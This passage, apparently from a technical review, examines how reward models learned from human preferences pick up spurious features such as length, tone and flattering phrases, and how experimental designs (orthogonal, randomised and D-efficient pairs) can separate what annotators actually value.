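In 2022, Tien and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem for rewards learned from preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites their work for the point that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from wrong alternatives.

Tien and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target. In the training data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward. The learned reward was higher for faster movement, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. It succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the result. This did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which is needed to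 calculate the reward.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of correlation on text with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They defined the true reward as

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

and labelled the response with the higher reward as the winner. They then selected training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the differences in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward models got the text and the winner but not the scores. One test set had the same correlation as the training set. The other contained only pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following favoured different responses, for a correlation of −0.8.

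| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs and by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would have missed most of the damage. Correlation in training explains only part of the gap between the columns, which is already 4.8 points in the first row. Conflicting features partly cancel out, which probably makes the better response harder to pick.

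Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without any selection. The experiment is cleaner than real data in other ways, since its labels came from a formula with only two features and no annotator noise. Noise might matter, because in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, noisy preferences made the trained robots much worse even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high.

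In the second experiment, the labeller's aim depends on the type of prompt. HH-RLHF has a "helpful" part, with ordinary requests for assistance, and a "harmless" part, with prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. Annotators judged responses in the helpful part for helpfulness and those in the harmless part for harmlessness. The original data therefore do not show how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge responses to a harmful prompt, or how someone who cares about harmlessness would judge responses to an ordinary request.

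An earlier research team had added synthetic labels for these missing cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used them to build training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the aim matched the prompt type in 50% to 100% of pairs. They compared three reward models, all of which received the labeller's aim as an input:

- The base model passes the text and the aim through one network.
- The two-headed model first builds a representation of the text without using the aim, then computes the reward with a separate output for each aim.
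- The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the labeller's aim from this representation. Training changes the representation to make the guesses fail, so that it keeps less information about the prompt type.

| Training pairs in which aim and prompt type match | Base, mismatched test pairs | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
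| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% |

When every training pair matched, all three models did only slightly better than guessing on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model did worst. The base model's accuracy on matched pairs, however, rose from 60.9% to 64.1%. If all the available data matched, a developer would see only the accuracy on matched pairs and might conclude that tying the aim to the prompt had improved the model.

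The adversarial method helped when the data included some mismatched pairs. With 20% mismatched pairs it reached 61.3%, better than the base model with 50%. With 10%, it didn't reach that level. So a better training method can make up for some missing variety, but only if the data includes at least a few pairs of the missing kind.

It also replaces the missing variation with the assumption that information revealing the labeller's aim is irrelevant to the reward. This seems risky when aim and prompt type always match. Whether a request is harmful then reveals the aim, but a model may need that information to judge whether an answer is harmless. The method also requires a record of each labeller's aim, which developers rarely have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the model has inherent limits, and recommend collecting data in which someone deliberately varies the features.

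### Adjusting for length and style

The simplest repair is to include a suspect feature in the regression. Movva and colleagues use

log-odds that A wins = α + βz + γℓ

where z is the feature of interest, ℓ is the difference in length, β and γ are their weights, and α allows for a general tendency to pick A. The weight β then describes how z relates to choices among pairs with the same difference in length.

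If few pairs differ in z but not length, or in length but not z, the estimate relies on the formula's assumptions. One is that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount, whether the response has 20 words or 2,000. Another is that no feature left out of the formula is correlated with z once length is held fixed.

The second assumption can fail badly. In the earlier case, length, tone and correctness differ in every pair, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two, and an annotator cares only about correctness, with a weight of 1.8. An analyst who records only tone would estimate its weight at 1.53, when the true weight is zero. Adding length to the regression lowers that estimate to 0.83, which removes less than half of the error. Length also gets a weight of 0.83, though its true weight is zero too. The regression attributes part of the effect of correctness to each feature because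 both are correlated with it.

In 2025, researchers at Chatbot Arena added the emotional tone of responses to the features they adjust for. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) calls the analysis observational and notes that a positive tone may go along with better answers. If it does, some of the apparent effect of tone is due to the quality of the answers.

Adjusting for length removes the advantage of padding, but it can also remove some of the advantage of completeness, since complete answers tend to be longer.

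### Penalising a named feature

Another approach changes how developers train the reward model. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that changing only an irrelevant feature of a response should not change its reward. Checking this directly would require two versions of each response, which they consider hard to produce, so they use a weaker condition: the reward should be statistically independent of the irrelevant feature.

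To apply it to length, they sort responses into groups by length and minimise

choice-prediction loss + λ × (differences between the groups' reward distributions).

The first term is the usual training objective. The second measures how much the distribution of rewards differs between short and long responses, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues point out that independence is necessary but not sufficient for the property they want. A reward model could overrate length for some prompts and underrate it for others, and still give short and long responses the same distribution of rewards.

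The method assumes that the named feature is unrelated to true quality in the data. Suppose one response in each pair is correct, the correct response is longer in 95% of pairs, and the true reward is 1.8 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average true reward is then 1.71 for the longer responses and 0.09 for the shorter ones. The penalty would push these averages together, so it would penalise even a reward model that scored only correctness.

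The paper tests two versions of its method, one that compares rewards across all responses and one that compares them separately among the winners and among the losers. In a test of flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the winning response in 80% of pairs and to the losing one in the other 20%. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of prompts. That share fell to 63% with the version that pooled all responses and to 20% with the one that separated winners from losers. The researchers knew the phrase was irrelevant because they had inserted it themselves, and the pairs with the phrase on the losing side gave the method something to learn from.

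A test on film reviews gave less clear results. The language model had to label reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as music. The version that separated winners from losers cut the measured bias for music from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%. The pooled version cut the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions reduced bias and raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for the trade-off to future work, so a developer would have to test both versions on their own task.

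Having to name the feature is a limitation, because someone must suspect it in advance and it must be wholly irrelevant. The spoon's position in the feeding task isn't wholly irrelevant, and length might not be either, since annotators could reasonably prefer some detail without wanting padding.

### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not need a named feature. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part, meant to hold what annotators care about, and a remainder, meant to hold everything else. Only the causal part feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it carries. A separate network learns to predict the annotators' choices from the remainder, while training changes the remainder to make those predictions fail. The two parts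 together must also be enough to reconstruct the original representation, which discourages the model from discarding information.

On dialogue data, CausalRM ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On dialogue datasets it had not been trained on, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. CausalRM's average score for preferred solutions to maths problems hardly changed with their length, whereas the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

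The paper also tests a stock opening phrase. The researchers added it to 80% of winning responses and 20% of losing ones in the training data, then to 30% of all responses in the test data. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. This is a large improvement, though the training data still had useful variety. If the researchers added the phrase to each response independently, both responses or neither had it in 32% of pairs, and those pairs could teach the model about other features.

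It is less clear what the method would do without such variety. The training objective does not distinguish causal features from other predictive ones. If length predicts the annotators' choices, the adversarial network pushes information about length out of the remainder and towards the part that determines the reward. If correctness already predicts the same choices, the limit on information may then remove length, but it could just as well remove correctness, which is harder to read from a text. CausalRM therefore relies on the assumption that the way to predict choices using the least information is also the one that reflects what annotators care about. When two features are perfectly aliased, the choices provide no evidence for that assumption.

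### Asking annotators for reasons

Developers can also add information to passive pairs by asking annotators to explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries this on simulated robot tasks, using the reasons to steer the reward towards the relevant features. With more comparisons, the method that used reasons kept improving, while standard methods improved only slightly and soon levelled off. The paper attributes the standard methods' results to the extra data reinforcing their reliance on misleading features.

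An annotator's written reason can distinguish features that the choice alone cannot. An annotator who writes "Canberra is the capital" has pointed to correctness, even if the response was also longer and more confident. But when the pairs don't vary these features separately, using the reason means trusting the annotator's account, and people are not always good at explaining their own choices. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment with the features their method had found. In 60% of cases the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The explanations clearly contain information about how the responses differed, but an annotator can mention a real difference, such as the list format of a travel plan, that didn't decide the choice.

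## Orthogonal and randomised designs

An analyst who designs the comparison pairs decides which features differ in each one, and so chooses the difference vectors, instead of relying on passive pairs to vary the features separately often enough. The best design depends on whether the analyst wants only an average weight for each feature or also wants to know how the features interact.

### Four pairs for three features

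Length, tone and correctness, with two levels each, give eight kinds of response. If the responses in a pair must differ in all three features, each kind can be paired only with its exact opposite, which leaves four types of pair.

| Response A | Response B | Length | Tone | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, confident, correct | short, hedged, wrong | + | + | + |
| long, hedged, wrong | short, confident, correct | + | − | − |
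| short, confident, wrong | long, hedged, correct | − | + | − |
| short, hedged, correct | long, confident, wrong | − | − | + |

The Australian pair belongs in the first row. We can check that the features vary separately by multiplying two columns row by row and adding up the results. Length times tone gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero. The products for the other two pairs of columns also add up to zero, so the columns are uncorrelated and the design is orthogonal.

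If an analyst splits N pairs equally between the four types and the choices are close to even, each weight has a variance of 4/N, as in the earlier example with uncorrelated features.

Changing one feature at a time requires three times as many pairs as the orthogonal set for the same precision. A third of the pairs would differ only in length, a third only in tone and a third only in correctness, so only N/3 pairs provide information about each weight, and its variance is 12/N. In the orthogonal set, every pair provides information about every weight, because the effects of the other features balance out across the four types.

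Nyarko and Schwabe (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes*. With K two-level features, pairs that differ in d of them give, on average, information about each weight in proportion to d/K. With ten features, changing one at a time would therefore take ten times as many pairs as changing all ten to get the same information about each weight.

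The proof assumes that every choice is close to even. If all three weights are 0.6, the orthogonal set still has the lower variance, at 5.2/N against 13.1/N. But if correctness has a weight of 3 and the other features have no effect, the correct response wins 95% of the pairs in the orthogonal set, so these choices give little information about length. The variance of the length weight is then 22/N, compared with 12/N for pairs that differ only in length. In this example, changing one feature at a time gives lower variance for length and tone once the weight on correctness passes about 2.3. D-efficient designs can use a rough guess at the weights to avoid such one-sided pairs.

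Single-feature pairs are also easier to interpret. If two responses differ only in how confident they sound, the share of annotators who pick the more confident one measures the effect of tone without a regression.

### What a fraction gives up

A full factorial design contains every combination of the features' levels. *Efficient Experimental Designs Using Computerized Searches* (Kuhfeld, 1997) gives an example with five product features, two with two levels and three with three, which make 108 combinations. A full factorial lets an analyst estimate main effects and interactions separately. A main effect is the effect of one feature averaged over the levels of the others. An interaction is the amount by which one feature's effect changes with the level of another.

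Full factorials soon get too large, so analysts often use a fractional factorial, a subset chosen to keep the main effects separate, such as the 64 cards in Green and colleagues' credit card study. The smaller size means that some effects are aliased. Kuhfeld explains that analysts grade fractions by "resolution". A resolution III design separates the main effects from each other but aliases some of them with two-way interactions. A resolution V design separates all the main effects and two-way interactions but needs more combinations. Marketing researchers frequently use resolution III.

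*A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Carson, Louviere and Wasi, 2009) uses simulated choices to show how including only half of the feature combinations can bias the estimated weights. The simulation used three features coded −1 and +1, with true weights of −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and gave every two-way interaction a weight of 0.25. Each choice was between one combination and a fixed alternative with all features set to zero. With all eight combinations, the estimated weights averaged −1.04, 0.51 and 0.51. With half of the combinations and the same number of choices, they averaged −0.77, 0.15 and 0.14.

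This happened because, in every combination they kept, the product of any two features is the negative of the third. The choices therefore identify only each feature's weight minus the interaction between the other two, which is −1.25 for the first feature. The program estimated −0.77 for the first feature and 0.50 for the interaction, and the difference, −1.27, is close to that value. But it divided the difference between the two arbitrarily, and more choices from the same four combinations would not have improved the division.

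### Interactions and level overlap

The four opposite pairs use all eight kinds of response but give no information about two-way interactions. With levels coded −1 and +1, a two-way interaction is the product of two features. Reversing both features leaves the product unchanged, since (−x)(−y) = xy. Both responses in a pair therefore have the same interaction value, which cancels out of the comparison.

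Suppose one annotator always values length at 0.6 and correctness at 1.8. A second annotator likes length only in correct answers, and gives a long correct answer a reward of 2.4, a short correct answer 1.2 and any wrong answer 0. Neither annotator cares about tone.

| Comparison | Length always helps | Length helps only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct beats short and wrong | 92% | 92% |
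| Long and wrong beats short and correct | 23% | 23% |
| Long beats short, both correct | 65% | 77% |
| Long beats short, both wrong | 65% | 50% |

The opposite pairs can reveal only what is in the first two rows, so the analyst would estimate a length weight of 0.6 for both annotators. To tell the annotators apart, the analyst needs level overlap, meaning pairs in which the responses match in some features. Here the responses must match in correctness and differ in length, or the reverse.

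Nyarko and Schwabe show that when pairs differ in d of K features, the information about each two-way interaction is proportional to d(K − d). It is zero when every feature differs and highest when about half do. For three features, their formulas give the following variances when the analyst uses all pairs of a given kind equally often and choices are close to even.

| Features that differ in each pair | Variance of a weight | Variance of the change in a weight when another feature changes level |
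|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/N | 24/N |
| 2 | 6/N | 24/N |
| 3 | 4/N | not identified |

Pairs that differ in two features are therefore a good compromise. For features with more than two levels, *Optimal Paired Comparison Experiments for Second-Order Interactions* (2019) reports that designs for main effects and two-way interactions should have the options in each pair match on about 1/v of the features, where v is the number of levels. The paper also notes that comparing options on many features is mentally demanding, which is another reason to let some match.

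An analyst who only wants to rank features by their average effect may not need the interactions, but they matter a great deal when the responses to be scored already share a feature. If a language model's 16 candidate answers are all wrong, a reward model that assigns length a value of 0.6 will score a long one highest, although length would make no difference to the second annotator. If the answers are all correct, the same reward model will give length too little weight. A purely additive reward model could make both mistakes even if it fit every opposite pair perfectly.

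### Random levels and the average marginal component effect

Political scientists often let a computer draw the levels at random instead of selecting a fraction. In a study of voters, the computer might draw each candidate's party, education and region independently. In the running example, it would set each of the three features independently for each response, with equal odds for the two levels.

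Each feature then differs in half of the pairs, so the variance of a weight is 8/N, double that of the orthogonal set. But the design has plenty of level overlap, and the change in a weight has a variance of 32/N. One in eight pairs is wasted because it contains two responses of the same kind.

Random draws can also leave features correlated by chance. Carson and colleagues tested this with 243 simulated choices per study. Their main result, an estimate of willingness to pay, had a standard deviation of 0.38 with a designed set of choices, and 0.41, 0.35 and 0.52 with three random sets. Drawing new levels for every annotator reduces the risk of one bad set, but Carson and colleagues warn that it makes differences in taste harder to separate from differences in what each person saw.

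The usual quantity of interest in these studies is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes level. For length, the calculation has three steps:

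1. Take a combination of tone and correctness, and find how often annotators would choose a long response with that combination.
2. Subtract how often they would choose a short response with the same combination.
3. Average the differences over all combinations, using their frequencies in the design.

The probabilities in the first two steps are averages over annotators and competing responses. If the computer drew all levels independently, the AMCE is the share of long responses that won minus the share of short responses that won. This result does not require a linear reward or the Bradley-Terry formula, but it assumes that earlier comparisons and the order of the responses do not affect the choice.

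The AMCE's drawback is that it depends on how common the other features are. Of the two annotators in the table above, the one who always likes length has an AMCE of length of 11 percentage points when half of the responses are correct, and the one who likes length only in correct answers has an AMCE of 10 points. When 90% are correct, the figures become 13 and 23 points. The annotators' tastes have not changed, but the second annotator now sees far more correct answers, the only ones in which length matters to them.

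The formula in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) has a separate term for the frequencies of the other features. An analyst can therefore estimate the differences in a balanced experiment and then average them using frequencies from ordinary responses. The competing responses matter too, so the analyst has to reweight whole pairs.

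### Combinations that are hard to write

So far, every combination of features has been available. But some combinations are rare, such as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of answers that are both complete and concise, and a very short but complete answer to a complicated question may be impossible.

Suppose the features are length and completeness, and nobody can write a short complete answer. The analyst can still compare long answers that differ in completeness, and incomplete answers that differ in length. If N pairs are split equally between these two comparisons, each estimated weight has a variance of 8/N, compared with 4/N if all four kinds of answer were available. Replacing some of these pairs with pairs that differ in both features lowers the variance to 7.5/N at best.

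The analyst also can't estimate the interaction between length and completeness, because the pairs show the effect of length only for incomplete answers. Applying that effect to complete answers assumes it is the same for both. In a randomised design, if the computer leaves out short complete answers, long answers will be complete more often than short ones. Comparing their raw win rates would then attribute some of the effect of completeness to length.

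Product researchers usually exclude unrealistic combinations, such as the best features at the lowest price, and have a computer search for a good design among the rest, as Kuhfeld describes. For written responses, less extreme levels may help, such as 60 and 150 words instead of 10 and 300. An analyst could also choose questions with short complete answers, like the one about Australia's capital, but the weights might not hold for harder questions.

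### Correctness, explanations and sources in AI answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered full factorial experiment that varied whether an AI answer was correct, whether it had an explanation and whether it had three clickable sources. Each of the 308 participants, all US adults, answered eight two-choice factual questions and saw one response to each from a fictional AI system called Theta. Every participant saw all eight combinations once, and the researchers randomised which question came with which combination.

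Participants gave their own answer and rated Theta's response on several scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta and how they rated the justification for its answer.

| Measure | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Theta correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreement, Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
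| Justification rating, Theta correct | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Justification rating, Theta wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Averaged over the other features, an explanation raised the justification rating by 2.18 points, sources by 0.84 and correctness by 0.22. The effect of correctness was small partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed plausible.

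The effects were not additive. For correct answers, an explanation added 2.94 points without sources but 1.54 with them. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8, averaged over responses with and without explanations.

Since half of Theta's answers were wrong, the average effect of sources on agreement was −2 points. If 90% had been correct and the effects within each group had stayed the same, the average would have been almost +3, so applying the experiment's average to a system that accurate would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

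Explanation was still confounded with length, even though the design crossed explanations with the other features. The researchers made the versions without explanations by deleting everything after the opening answer, so explained responses were much longer. The 2.18-point effect therefore combines the value of the reasons with any general preference for longer text.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Participants agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

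These ratings also measure something different from a paired choice. A participant who sees one wrong answer may have no reason to doubt it, but an annotator who sees "Sydney" next to "Canberra" knows that at least one is wrong, so correctness could carry more weight in pairs. A paired choice would also reveal which of two responses a participant prefers when they give both the same high rating. There is no fixed way to convert 2.18 rating points into log-odds.

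### Crossed features in paired human choices

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) crossed answer type with length and had people compare the answers in pairs. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions with six types of answer, each in versions of about 100 and about 50 words, and edited the answers by hand when GPT-4 did not follow their instructions. Crowd workers judged all 5,280 ordered pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of them.

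The paper reports Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A gap of 100 points corresponds to log-odds of 0.58, or a 64% chance of winning, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Answer type | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
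| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Wu and Aji do not report feature weights, but the ratings allow a rough estimate. Among crowd workers, the longer version of an answer scored 93 points higher on average across the six answer types, or 0.53 in log-odds. Answers with no errors scored only 50 points higher than answers with several major factual errors, or 0.28 in log-odds. Experts gave more weight to avoiding major errors (234 points) than to length (154 points), but their figures are much less certain because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

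This is good evidence that length can outweigh correctness even when the two vary separately, at least for crowd workers who could not easily check the facts. The workers may still have cared about correctness, because they probably missed most of the errors. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, crowd workers gave almost the same rating to short answers with no errors (963) and short answers with several major ones (955). The small weight therefore describes correctness as the workers perceived it. Length also includes some useful detail, since a 100-word answer has room for more advice than a 50-word one.

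The design crosses length with errors, but no answer has both factual and language mistakes, so it cannot show how the two kinds of mistake interact. It also does not vary confidence.

Language models could judge large crossed designs more cheaply than people, but they may weight features differently. GPT-4 rated the long error-free answers 386 points above the short ones, compared with 121 points for crowd workers. Hung and colleagues replaced the respondents in six published conjoint studies with five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models sometimes got the direction of an effect right but did poorly on its size and on differences between groups. Newer models might do better, but they would need to be tested against human choices in the same way.

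### From designed pairs to ordinary responses

A balanced design contains many responses that people rarely see, such as long, confident, wrong answers to easy questions. To check whether the weights estimated from it also apply to ordinary pairs, an analyst can measure the same features in a set of those pairs and use the weights to predict people's choices. The analyst should compare predicted and actual win rates separately for each combination of features in the two responses, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall accuracy figure.

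Suppose most ordinary answers are correct and annotators prefer longer answers only when the answers are correct. Weights from the four opposite pairs predict that the longer of two correct answers will win 65% of the time, but it wins 77%. If the longer of two wrong answers wins only 50% of the time, the likely explanation is an interaction between length and correctness that the design could not detect.

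Correct designed weights can still predict ordinary pairs poorly. In the earlier example, an analyst records only length for an annotator who cares only about correctness, and the longer response wins 82% of the pairs. The correct causal weight for length is zero, which predicts a 50% win rate, whereas the biased weight from passive pairs predicts 82%. Prediction on ordinary pairs is therefore a fair test of the designed weights only if the analyst has measured the other features that matter.

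It can also be hard to tell why results from the two kinds of data disagree. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to otherwise identical answers raised justification ratings, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that more citations were associated with a lower win rate among human judges. Adding a first source may help where adding a tenth does not, or answers with many citations may have had other faults. An experiment that varied the number of sources in paired responses would help distinguish these explanations.

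## D-efficient designs

The four orthogonal pairs give the most precise weights when every choice is close to even, but some of them become much less useful when annotators' clear preferences make the outcome nearly certain. Suppose length, tone and correctness each have a weight of 1. The table shows the chance p that response A wins each pair and the factor p(1 − p), which determines how much the pair adds to the information matrix.

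| Difference vector (length, tone, correctness) | Log-odds that A wins | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.197 |

A long, confident, correct response almost always beats a short, hedged, wrong one, so a choice between them has less than a quarter of the weight of a choice on any other pair. An analyst who expects this can give annotators other pairs instead. To compare designs, the analyst needs a single number that summarizes the information matrix.

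### D-error and A-error

Let M be the information matrix of a design and K the number of feature weights. The two usual summaries of M⁻¹, the approximate covariance matrix of the estimates, are

D-error = det(M⁻¹)^(1/K)

A-error = trace(M⁻¹) / K.

A-error is the average variance of the estimated weights. D-error uses the determinant of their covariance matrix, which reflects the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie, so it also accounts for correlations between the errors in different weights. Doubling the number of pairs halves both measures, so a design with a 10% lower D-error than another of the same size can match it with about 10% fewer pairs. A design that leaves some weights unidentified has an infinite D-error.

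Rose and Bliemer (2005), in *Sample optimality in the design of stated choice experiments*, explain that A-error fell out of favour because it ignores the covariances and a single large variance can dominate it. A-error also depends on the units. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words can change which design has the lowest A-error, but not which has the lowest D-error. However, a search can lower D-error while making some weights less precise.

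In the running example, the analyst can drop the (+1, +1, +1) pair and divide all N choices equally among the other three.

| Measure | All four pairs | Without (+1, +1, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| D-error | 6.8/N | 6.1/N |
| Variance of one weight (A-error) | 7.4/N | 7.6/N |
| Variance of the difference between two weights | 10.2/N | 7.6/N |
| Variance of the sum of all three weights | 36/N | 46/N |

D-error falls by about 11%, to the lowest value that any mix of pairs made from the eight kinds of response can give, but the variance of each weight rises slightly. The analyst dropped the pair that measured the sum of the weights directly, so the sum becomes less certain. Comparisons between features become more precise because more of the choices now set one feature against another. The new design therefore suits someone who wants to know whether annotators care more about length or correctness,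 but not someone who wants to predict how often a response that is better in every way will win.

Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, make a similar point about marketing. Managers rarely act on the weights themselves, but want to know, for example, whether consumers value a feature more than its price. An analyst with one such question can use what Bliemer and Rose call a C-efficient design, which minimises the variance of the quantity that answers it. Rose and Bliemer's 2005 paper proposes another criterion, S-efficiency. If the estimate of a weight β has variance v/N, where N is the sample size, it becomes statistically significant at the 5% level when N reaches about 3.84 × v/β². An S-efficient design minimises the largest such N over all the weights, so it puts more emphasis on features with small effects.

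### The four principles

Until the 1990s, analysts usually built choice designs as if all the weights were zero. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that reasonable guesses at the weights lead to better designs. They describe an efficient design as a compromise between four principles:

- Level balance: each level of a feature appears equally often.
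- Orthogonality: the levels of different features are uncorrelated.
- Minimal overlap: the options in a choice set share as few levels as possible.
- Utility balance: the options in a choice set are about equally attractive.

The first three criteria do not depend on the weights, and the four orthogonal pairs meet them perfectly. Dropping the pair (+1, +1, +1) improves utility balance but makes the design non-orthogonal, since any two features then have a correlation of −1/3.

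Perfect utility balance would ruin the design. If both responses in every pair are equally appealing, then β·d = 0 for every difference vector d, and the data contain no information in the direction of β. In the running example, such pairs include long against confident and confident against correct, with the other feature held fixed. Annotators would choose each response half the time, which maximises p(1 − p). But annotators with weights of 3, 3 and 3 would do the same, as would annotators with no preferences, so the analyst could learn that the features matter equally but not whether they matter at all.

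Huber and Zwerina improved utility balance in two ways. Swapping exchanges the levels of a feature between options in the same choice set. Relabelling renames a feature's levels throughout the design, which changes the combinations being compared but keeps the balance between levels. Across five designs, these methods reduced the number of respondents needed for a given level of error by 10% to 50%. The 11% gain in the running example is near the bottom of this range, partly because there are only eight kinds of response to choose from.

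### Searching for a design

With more features, nobody can find the best design by hand or check every possibility. Bliemer and Rose give the example of laptops with three features of three levels each. These make 27 possible laptops and 729 ordered pairs, and there are about 200 trillion ways to choose six of those pairs, ignoring the order of the six. Analysts therefore have a computer improve a design step by step and accept a good result that may not be the best one.

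Zwerina, Huber and Kuhfeld (1996), in *A General Method for Constructing Efficient Choice Designs*, use an exchange algorithm:

1. List the candidates, which are all the combinations of levels that an option may have. The analyst can leave out combinations that are impossible to write or manufacture.
2. Fill the choice sets with random candidates and calculate the D-error, using the guessed weights.
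3. Take the first option in the first set, try every candidate in its place, and keep whichever gives the lowest D-error.
4. Do the same for each of the other options in the design.
5. Go through the whole design again, and stop when a full pass brings no further improvement.
6. Repeat the search from several other random starts and keep the best design.

The restarts matter because the algorithm changes one option at a time, so it can get stuck at a design that no single change improves, even though changing two options together would.

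The method also works for choice sets with more than two options. The contribution of a set to the information matrix is then

Σ p_j (x_j − x̄)(x_j − x̄)ᵀ,

where x_j lists the features of option j, p_j is the probability that people choose it, and x̄ is the average of the options' features weighted by those probabilities. With two options, this reduces to the earlier p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

Zwerina and colleagues' first example has nine sets of three options, with three levels for each feature. The search found a design with a D-error of 0.192 for the main effects when all weights are zero. This value shows that the design meets the first three principles perfectly. A three-level feature has two free weights if its level weights must sum to zero. When each level appears once in every set, the information matrix for those two weights has 6 on the diagonal and 3 off it, so its determinant is 27. If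 the features are also uncorrelated, the D-error is 27^(−1/2), which is 0.192.

When the model also included one interaction, the D-error was 0.306. Part of the increase arises because D-error now averages over the interaction's weight as well. There is also a real loss of precision, because estimating an interaction requires level overlap and estimating main effects does not. An analyst has to specify which interactions the program should allow for, because a design that is excellent for one model may be poor or useless for another.

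For nonzero weights, the paper reports a D-error of 0.630 for a design that assumed zero weights and 0.399 for one found by a search that used the true weights. The second D-error is 37% lower, so that design would need about 37% fewer respondents to match the first. This comparison favors the search method because the search had exactly the right weights.

### Adding designed pairs to passive data

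Developers who already have passive pairs can keep them and add to them. The information matrices of two independent sets of pairs add together, so new pairs are most valuable where the existing pairs provide little information. The same search can hold the passive pairs fixed and look for the best pairs to add.

In the earlier case of 1,000 passive pairs, all three features differ, and the differences in any two features have a correlation of 0.9. With weights near zero, the variance of each weight is 0.027. The table shows the effect of adding 100 pairs.

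| Data | Variance of each weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 passive pairs | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| With 100 more passive pairs | 0.025 | 0.157 |
| With 100 orthogonal pairs | 0.014 | 0.117 |
| With 100 orthogonal pairs, leaving out (+1, +1, +1) | 0.012 | 0.109 |

The 100 orthogonal pairs cut the variance almost in half. Passive collection would need about 970 more pairs to do the same, nearly ten for each designed pair. The designed pairs are more informative because the passive data already determine the sum of the weights quite precisely but contain little information about the differences between them. For the same reason, leaving out (+1, +1, +1), a kind of pair already common in the passive data, helps in the last row even though no choice is predictable when the weights are near zero.

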